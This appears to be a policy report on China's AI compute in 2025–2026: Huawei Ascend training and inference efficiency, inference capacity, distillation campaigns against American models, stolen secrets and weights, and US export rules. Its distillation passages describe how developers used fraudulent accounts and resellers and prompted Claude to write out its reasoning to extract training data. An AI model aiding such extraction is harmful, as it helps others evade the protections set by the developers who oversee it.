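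The true efficiency may have been lower. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million and the chips were 910Bs, they averaged at most about 16 percent of their peak speed, including lost time. By the same calculation, DeepSeek reached 35 percent on its H800s. The comparison is rough because the calculation leaves out the computation used for attention, and Meituan trained partly on very long texts.

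Meituan designed the model around its hardware. The model stores common sequences of tokens in a table with 135 billion parameters, which replaces some calculation with memory lookups. Meituan also divided the work among the chips in six ways and grouped up to 48 servers into each superpod, which it says made pretraining about 30 percent faster. In Meituan's own tests, the model scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It did worse in outside tests, performing at around the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

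The Xing 4 run is better documented. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology, explains how the engineers fitted the model to the 910C. The chip is good at multiplying large tables of numbers but relatively weak at the smaller operations in between, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10 percent faster.

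On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, they then replaced pipeline parallelism with the kind of sharding that Sun and colleagues describe, which cut a training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. Later changes cut it to 24.5 seconds. By the 6-FLOP rule, the cluster was then running at only 2 to 5 percent of its peak speed, depending on whether a "processor" means a whole 910C or one of its two halves. But the texts in this test were 262,144 tokens long, and the rule is of little use at that length. In one measurement, the component that picks which earlier tokens the model should attend to took 60 of a layer's 115 milliseconds. The result shows how much time long texts take on this hardware, but it can't be compared with DeepSeek's 35 percent.

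The engineers also found that small delays matter more in a larger cluster. Reserving some of each server's CPU cores for training sped it up by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. China Telecom is now training models with about a trillion parameters on Ascends. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes an earlier series of its models, also trained on Ascends from start to finish, the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters.

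### DeepSeek V4 and the later stages

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but Huawei didn't say for which stage. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the Huawei chips could handle much of DeepSeek's post-training, but they found no proof that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them. They think DeepSeek still reserves NVIDIA chips for its most important runs.

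The Shenzhen city government says a team that includes Huawei post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, on Ascends after the model's release (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on post-training the V4 models on Ascends, describes a smaller job in which 128 chips fine-tuned V4-Flash for 800 steps. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used nearly 18,000 times as many. These runs show that Ascends can adapt a very large finished model, which is also what someone with stolen weights would want to do, but they are weak evidence about pretraining.

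Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final training run for a frontier model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish the run in five days. The final run may be only a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop such a model. A Chinese developer would therefore need a cluster of this size for many months, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs for all its customers in 2026.

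### How well Ascends run finished models

Ascends compare better with NVIDIA's chips in inference than in training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 does as much inference as three to five Ascends, and as much training as eight to ten. They expect the 950DT to use about as much energy per token as the GB300. The two companies' chips may also cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth, since Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which has twice the bandwidth.

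These are calculations, and actual use can be much harder. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. One graded the answers of 20 other language models, and the other answered questions about images. Both worked only after Yu made 12 changes to the inference software and turned off several features that would have made it faster. Some faults were hard to notice because the program started normally and then crashed on the first real request or silently produced wrong results.

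Even then, memory errors inside the chips repeatedly crashed the grading service. Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output was highest with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, output fell and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. In theory, a server like this should produce more with larger batches, so the software probably caused much of the lost capacity.

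Yu's measurements are coarse and cover one server and one version of the software. The study also tested demanding features, and a company like DeepSeek has far more engineers for such work. But V4-Flash was easier in one respect, because the inference software already included a version of it for Ascends, while someone who stole an American model might first have to write one for that model.

### Is inference capacity plentiful?

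Chinese developers could use a stolen model right away if they had spare inference chips, but DeepSeek's situation suggests that they don't have many. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with V4-Pro, after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. They estimate demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Most of the tokens processed would be prompts and earlier conversation, which the model only has to read.

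If 70 percent of tokens went through Flash (its estimated share of DeepSeek's AI-agent traffic) and the rest through Pro, the chips could process about 6 to 10 trillion tokens a day. That might just cover paying customers, but it would leave little for DeepSeek's free chatbot or for generating rollouts, let alone for running a larger stolen model. DeepSeek also has NVIDIA chips, and SemiAnalysis reported before V4 came out that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

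SemiAnalysis also reports that Chinese companies stretch their supply by processing users' requests in large batches and by running prefill and decode on separate chips, an arrangement that suits the 950PR. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the shortage to get worse, because demand for computing power is growing faster than China's production. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion memory supply agreement with CXMT, and Tencent has a long-term one, which suggests both expect memory to remain scarce.

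Smaller Chinese chip makers relieve the shortage somewhat. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of the year. Developers can hardly combine different makes in one training run because each has its own software and links, but this matters less for inference. Imported H200s and chips rented abroad also add to the supply.

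Even if companies face a shortage, a government could still have enough chips for its own priorities. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s could run about 10,000 copies of a stolen model with 100 billion active parameters. The 910C and 950DT have roughly the H100's memory bandwidth, so on paper about 1,000 of them could do the same. If poor software wasted three-quarters of that capacity, the government would need 4,000, or about half a percent of the 750,000 Ascends with HBM that Huawei will make in 2026. The 10,000 copies could search for weaknesses in foreign computer systems or work on weapons research around the clock.

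To offer the same model to 100 million people, with one in ten using it at any given moment, a company would have to run 10 million copies. Even if software caused no loss of efficiency, that would take a million chips, more than Huawei's 2026 production of Ascends with HBM. At a quarter of the theoretical efficiency, it would take four million.

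## 2025–2026: distillation, theft and the law on model weights

A developer without enough chips to train a leading model can try to copy one. The best-documented way is distillation, which only requires asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers. American companies and agencies published detailed accusations of distillation in 2026. There is less public evidence of stolen secrets, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights.

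### How distillation saves computing power

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how this practice can help at each stage of training.

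For pretraining, the stronger model can write new text or remove errors and duplicates from text the developer already has. In supervised fine-tuning, a later stage, the new model learns to imitate good solutions to problems, which the stronger model can supply. Otherwise, the developer has to pay experts for solutions, or generate many attempts with its own model and keep the few that work. In reinforcement learning, the stronger model can write tasks and grade the attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language.

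Better fine-tuning also lets a model learn much more from reinforcement learning on the same chips. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. All 16 attempts fail on 85 percent of the problems, and with group relative policy optimization the model learns nothing from those problems. If the developer first trains the model on another model's solutions and this raises the success rate to 25 percent, all 16 attempts fail on only 1 percent of the problems.

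### What American companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that these exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The third column of the table divides that estimate in proportion to the number of exchanges.

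| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–325 billion | Programming and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe rewording |

Lambert's estimate implies 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average was only 1,000, the total would be 16 billion.

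Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from ordinary customers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

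Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It says the data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are specific, but the post doesn't include the underlying records, so readers have to trust Anthropic's analysis.

Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract its models' reasoning. It did not say who was behind the campaign. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs and has described how the copiers changed their methods as it added protections. These figures cover only campaigns that the companies detected and chose to disclose.

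CNAS argues that even a third of the Claude tokens would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, so a third of the Claude tokens would be 8 to 21 times as much. The labs' actual shares were far from equal, however. Lambert estimates that MiniMax collected at least 19 times as many tokens as were used to fine-tune R1, while DeepSeek collected fewer than were used.

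CNAS also counts the Chinese chips left free for other work because American servers generated the text. This saving is small. In the earlier stolen-model example, 1,000 H100s generate about 490,000 tokens per second, so they could produce even 400 billion tokens in nine and a half days. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on that many tokens would take another day and a half on the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used. Chinese developers had enough chips to generate this much text, but they didn't have a model that could write it as well. They probably saved more compute by skipping failed attempts and experiments.

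### What distillation can't transfer

Someone who distills a model gets samples of its behavior but not its weights, its design or the methods used to train it. The samples also cover only the tasks the copier asked about. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning, although CNAS says that carefully written prompts can still get some models to reveal it.

Distillation doesn't replace pretraining. Four hundred billion tokens is less than 3 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer that distills another model still needs a capable base model, chips for further training, and chips to serve the result to customers, while someone who stole the weights would need only the chips for serving.

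Nobody has measured how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. According to CNAS, the direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question, because the results can be explained in more than one way. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming skill is easier to extract or because Chinese developers care more about it.

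The indirect evidence suggests that distillation has a real benefit. Epoch AI found that it meaningfully improved some publicly available models on specific tests. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to run such campaigns if they brought no benefit. But distillation costs little compared with pretraining, so a company might find even a modest gain worthwhile.

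### The crackdown since September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026), it named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's post. The campaigns had been running since at least late 2024 and targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

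By then the companies had several defenses. Anthropic had built programs to detect suspicious patterns across accounts, tightened its checks on new customers and started sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic then stepped up their efforts to stop distillation, and the copying seems to have moved to other companies' models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who say many Chinese companies are now turning to Google's. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much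 harder to stop than direct extraction.

The Information also reported on October 28 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the three companies had commented, according to a Thai-language summary by RYT9 (2026). This remains an allegation from unnamed sources, whereas Anthropic itself published the account of its own systems.

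Chinese replies have been less detailed than the accusations. Martindale reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer about R1, though not about the later campaigns, when *Nature* published its paper on the model in September 2025. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems.

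DeepSeek has reportedly estimated that the US lead would grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation ended. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a possible lag of up to nine months, but attributes it to export controls and China's still-developing chips as well as the crackdown. DeepSeek's estimate is a developer's judgment about its own prospects, and it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of distillation.

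If the estimate is right, stopping distillation would also make stolen weights more valuable, because they would stay ahead of China's own models for longer. Developers who block distillation therefore have more reason to protect their weights.

### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

In the clearest case of stolen AI secrets, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The copying began in May 2022, five months before the first chip controls.

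In early 2023, an outside hacker also broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models, and OpenAI's executives believed the person had no ties to a foreign government.

In other cases thieves stole access to a model rather than the model itself. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen logins for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual images of people without their consent. CNAS cites the case to show how hard such networks are to pursue, because the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

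No comparable case seems to be public for the weights of a frontier model. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's CSET, testified before a congressional commission about how China acquires American AI. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and training on American models' outputs. It mentions weights only as something China may want to steal.

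In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked the weights of an older model. But the leaker was an insider and Mistral had already shared the model, so the case provides little evidence about whether a state could steal a closely guarded one.

The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. A careful thief would try to leave no trace, and a company or government that discovered a theft might keep it secret. Participants in Dean's second poll gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would notice a theft within a month.

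### Why the motive to steal has grown

Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited motives for stealing AI. American companies were trying to build the most capable systems almost regardless of cost, while Chinese companies wanted to reach as many users as possible with free models that were good enough for most purposes. Chinese models were about half a year behind, but that mattered less for reaching users. China was also wary of relying on American technology. It blocked American AI services, and as of April it had not bought any of the more powerful chips that Washington had recently allowed NVIDIA to sell.

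AI became more useful for hacking. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a leaderboard for such work. In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but did not offer it for general use. Lohn argued that China could therefore learn what Mythos can do only by stealing it. American AI companies also held lists of thousands of newly discovered, unfixed vulnerabilities, which an intelligence service might want even if it did not want the model.

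Withholding a model prevents ordinary customers from misusing it and competitors from distilling it. But it also makes theft the only way for an outsider to get its abilities. With no outputs to copy, the thief's own model stays further behind, so the formula gives a larger gain from theft.

In Lohn's account, chip controls are a minor part of the motive for stealing models. A country with plenty of chips would still want to know what a secret hacking model could do, and it would need relatively few chips to use one. Lohn also warns that the companies holding these models are young and have little experience with sophisticated spies.

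### Do chip controls cause copying?

CNAS, which supports export controls, describes copying as partly a response to them. It writes that the controls left China short of computing power, and that Chinese developers tried to overcome this by smuggling, renting and domestically producing chips, by industrial espionage, and by distillation. CNAS still wants stricter controls, because a developer needs chips to train on another model's outputs and to run the finished model.

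Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since large-scale extraction "requires access to advanced chips". The figures above don't support this well, because the extraction runs on American servers and learning from the results takes a small fraction of the computation needed for pretraining. Anthropic has a stronger case when it says that people who see fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls failed are overlooking how much of that progress came from American models, though it has a commercial interest in that explanation.

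Charles Sun makes the opposite case in the online magazine Lawfare. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that Chinese domestic policy drives developers to acquire abilities from every available source, and that tighter controls strengthen this drive in four steps:

1. Controls reduce the supply of foreign chips.
2. Developers become more dependent on Chinese chips, which the state subsidizes.
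3. That dependence gives them a stronger reason to follow the state's priorities.
4. To meet the performance targets that bring further support, they use whatever works, including distillation.

Washington then responds to the distillation with tighter controls, and the cycle starts again.

The subsidies are real and favor Chinese hardware. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 percent if it doesn't, up to 20 million yuan. Developers also have to register their models before offering them to the Chinese public, and moving a company abroad is risky. In April 2026 the government ordered Meta and Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, to abandon Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus.

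The last step of Sun's argument is its weak point. Sun shows that the state rewards companies for using domestic chips but gives no evidence that the companies most dependent on those chips distill the most. Sun also does not rule out a simpler explanation for distillation, that the best American models are easy to reach over the internet. The argument also gives little reason to expect looser controls to stop the copying, because the subsidies and the competition would remain. Sun accepts that existing controls have slowed some technology transfers and raised China's costs.

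House committees have concentrated on punishing distillation. The Homeland Security Committee's joint report attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation. In April 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill calls unauthorized extraction a threat to national security and would direct the government to identify, punish and deter it. According to CNAS, the Select Committee on the CCP found that major resellers of access to American models send their traffic over the networks of two state-linked companies, China Telecom and China Unicom.

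Technology theft is much older than the chip controls. Lohn traces it back more than 20 years to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defense contractors, and to Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. China therefore had reasons to steal before the controls existed, but this history doesn't show whether the controls increased copying.

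The timing of distillation doesn't settle the question either. The September advisory dates the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, after two rounds of controls. But the first reasoning models, whose outputs were especially useful for training, also appeared in late 2024. This period can hardly be compared with the years before the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first rule.

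Several other comparisons could help to separate the causes.

| Comparison | Result to expect if chip shortages are a major cause |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers with many chips and with few | Those with few chips distill more |
| The same developer before and after a rule change | Distillation rises after tighter rules and falls after looser ones |
| Chinese developers and those in countries without controls | Unrestricted developers distill competitors' models much less |
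| Models trained with and without distilled data | Distillation makes up for a large part of the missing computation |

American companies have the dated records needed for the first three comparisons, although they would have to allow for campaigns they didn't detect. The advisory lists Alibaba, which suggests that copying isn't confined to small startups, but Alibaba faces the same chip controls as those startups.

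tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a useful distinction. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they derive from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They consider distillation especially important because it may have a large effect and is relatively fixable.

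Losing chips may hurt Chinese developers at least as much as losing distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. This figure measures the time between releases, not the lag behind American models, so it can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's nine months. But it fits the view that distillation adds to a developer's computing power and can't replace it.

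### The law on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration introduced the first US export control written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a new entry, ECCN 4E091, to the control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sending these weights to any country required a license, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra.

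The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the main exemptions:

- Models whose weights were already widely available did not need a license.
- Closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold.
- Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights abroad without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo.

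The second exemption would have narrowed the control each time someone released a better open model. Lohn says Chinese companies led in open models by 2026, so their progress would have helped determine which American weights needed a license.

The rule could limit where companies legally sent their weights and require strict security where they stored the most advanced ones abroad, but a license requirement can't stop someone from stealing weights. The rule didn't cover distillation, which uses a model's answers rather than its weights.

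In practice, companies never had to comply with the rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the main compliance date as May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to decide how much risk to take, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to determine whether the department's press release counted as a rule. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule mainly about rented chips abroad. Morrison Foerster describes this as a formal end to most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

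Meanwhile, the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, and suspended access to both three days later because of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, Lutnick ordered the company not to give access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, according to a South China Morning Post article by Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

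The order went well beyond the control on weights, because it covered people who only used the models over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, explains that BIS had long held that foreign users were not receiving an export when they used a program on a company's American server, as long as they could not download it. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

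The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, once it had reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business). The episode shows that the government can restrict a particular model quickly without a general rule on weights. However, the government was responding to worries about what users could do with the models, and there is no sign that stolen weights were involved.

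It is also unclear whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation, Lohn told the commission. CNAS thinks that using or selling fraudulent accounts is probably a crime, but that even putting a Chinese developer on the government's export blacklist might not stop an American company from answering its requests. To close that gap, CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency and prohibit American companies from providing AI services to the developers responsible.

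## 2026: chip sales, rented chips abroad and the November rule

In January 2026 the United States made it easier for Chinese companies to buy powerful American chips, and in November it made it much harder for them to rent such chips in other countries. The January change brought few chips to China, because Beijing held back approvals and NVIDIA later stopped shipping. The November rule may matter more, since rented chips abroad provide about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

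### The January rule

Until January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. It then switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if they were already on sale in the United States. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

| Per chip | H20 | H200 | MI325X | January 2026 limit |
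|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,800 | 20,900 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 6.0 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 141 GB | 256 GB | None |

BIS probably chose the TPP limit to admit the MI325X, because the limit is so close to that chip's figure. NVIDIA's B300 exceeds both limits. Exporters also have to report a chip's link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it.

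Case-by-case review is only available if the exporter meets a list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can check:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau can be at most 50 percent of the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale.
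- The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer has to screen its own customers to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The 50 percent cap applies to each product separately. A company that had sold 400,000 units of a chip in the United States could sell up to 200,000 to China. Once American customers switch to newer chips, the cap for the old one stops growing.

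If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter has to list the intended remote users from China and several other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer and its customers can't share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the application didn't name. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s. Many Chinese developers release their models by publishing the weights.

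The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Applications to send the same chips from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data center outside China, still faced a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

### What the H200 offers

The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory. It has the same arithmetic speed and the same links, so it is as good for training as the H100, which the United States had kept out of China since 2022. The 10²⁶-FLOP run in the stolen-model example would take 100 days on about 29,000 H200s.

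The H200's advantage over the H20 for inference depends on the workload. The formula used earlier for the H20 gives the following output for eight chips running the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Users at once | Context per user | Eight H20s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10,000 tokens | 8,400 tokens per second | 10,000 tokens per second |
| 300 | 10,000 tokens | 9,100 tokens per second | 19,400 tokens per second |
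| 60 | 50,000 tokens | 3,200 tokens per second | 4,100 tokens per second |

In these examples, the H200 generates between 1.2 and 2.1 times as many tokens as the H20. Its arithmetic speed is 6.7 times the H20's, so it also processes prompts much faster. A buyer who switched from H20s to H200s would gain most in training, which the controls were originally meant to restrict.

### Why few H200s arrived

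As Lohn testified, China had bought none of these chips by April. In November, *Jensen Huang is back*, a Straits Times article by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), cited a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Beijing was also urging companies to use Chinese chips.

That one shipment had about two-thirds of the total arithmetic capacity and three-quarters of the total memory bandwidth of all the Ascends Huawei was expected to make in 2026. It contained enough chips for 20 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. By holding it back, the Chinese government denied its developers computing power they wanted, presumably to protect demand for domestic chips.

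NVIDIA then confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had received some US licenses. According to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, NVIDIA had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, so Chinese chip makers would have "a huge gap to fill" if NVIDIA stopped supplying H20s and H200s altogether.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could get around much of this by using chips that someone else had imported into another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules didn't apply to providing computing power over the cloud. It confirmed this view in 2014.

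The October 2023 rule required a license to sell the chips to Chinese companies anywhere, but a Malaysian company could buy chips for itself and rent them to a Chinese one. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Data centers that might have received chips without a valid license could keep using them until further notice.

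Wang estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that this supply would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is about twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. If the 30 percent and one million estimates are both right, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in total, but the estimates come from different organizations and may not count the same chips.

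Chips rented abroad are especially useful for training because they give customers access to NVIDIA's newest systems and familiar software. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that GB300s could in theory train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 about ten times as fast as the same number of Huawei's newest chips. Moonshot seems to depend on overseas chips for training, since it expects much longer gaps between major releases without them.

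Smuggled chips add to the supply inside China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips, nearly nine times the power that Huawei's Horinger site uses for computing.

### The rule of November 19

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment, here until January 19, 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had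 never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

The main part of the rule concerns rented chips. A supplier now needs a license to send controlled chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of these companies count too. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

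According to Morrison Foerster, the limit covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The requirement also applies when a data center changes its use after the chips have arrived, for example by taking on a large Chinese customer. It covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

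Data centers that already provided that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest for operators that need to buy more American chips and weaker for those that already have enough, at least until their chips need replacing.

The second part adds a license requirement for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This exemption seems to cover only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license for chips it planned to rent in large numbers to Chinese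 customers.

The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that select products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The agency reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as language models, so someone has to check what the customer uses the chips for. A customer that switched from recommending videos to training a language model could need a license.

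A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show that the products they order from an advanced factory are not restricted AI chips. This could prevent arrangements like the one in which Huawei got processors from TSMC through a shell company. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

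BIS didn't express the threshold as a number of chips or a training run size, so the following figures are unofficial calculations based on the chips' specifications and the assumptions in the stolen-model example.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 = about 760 H100s

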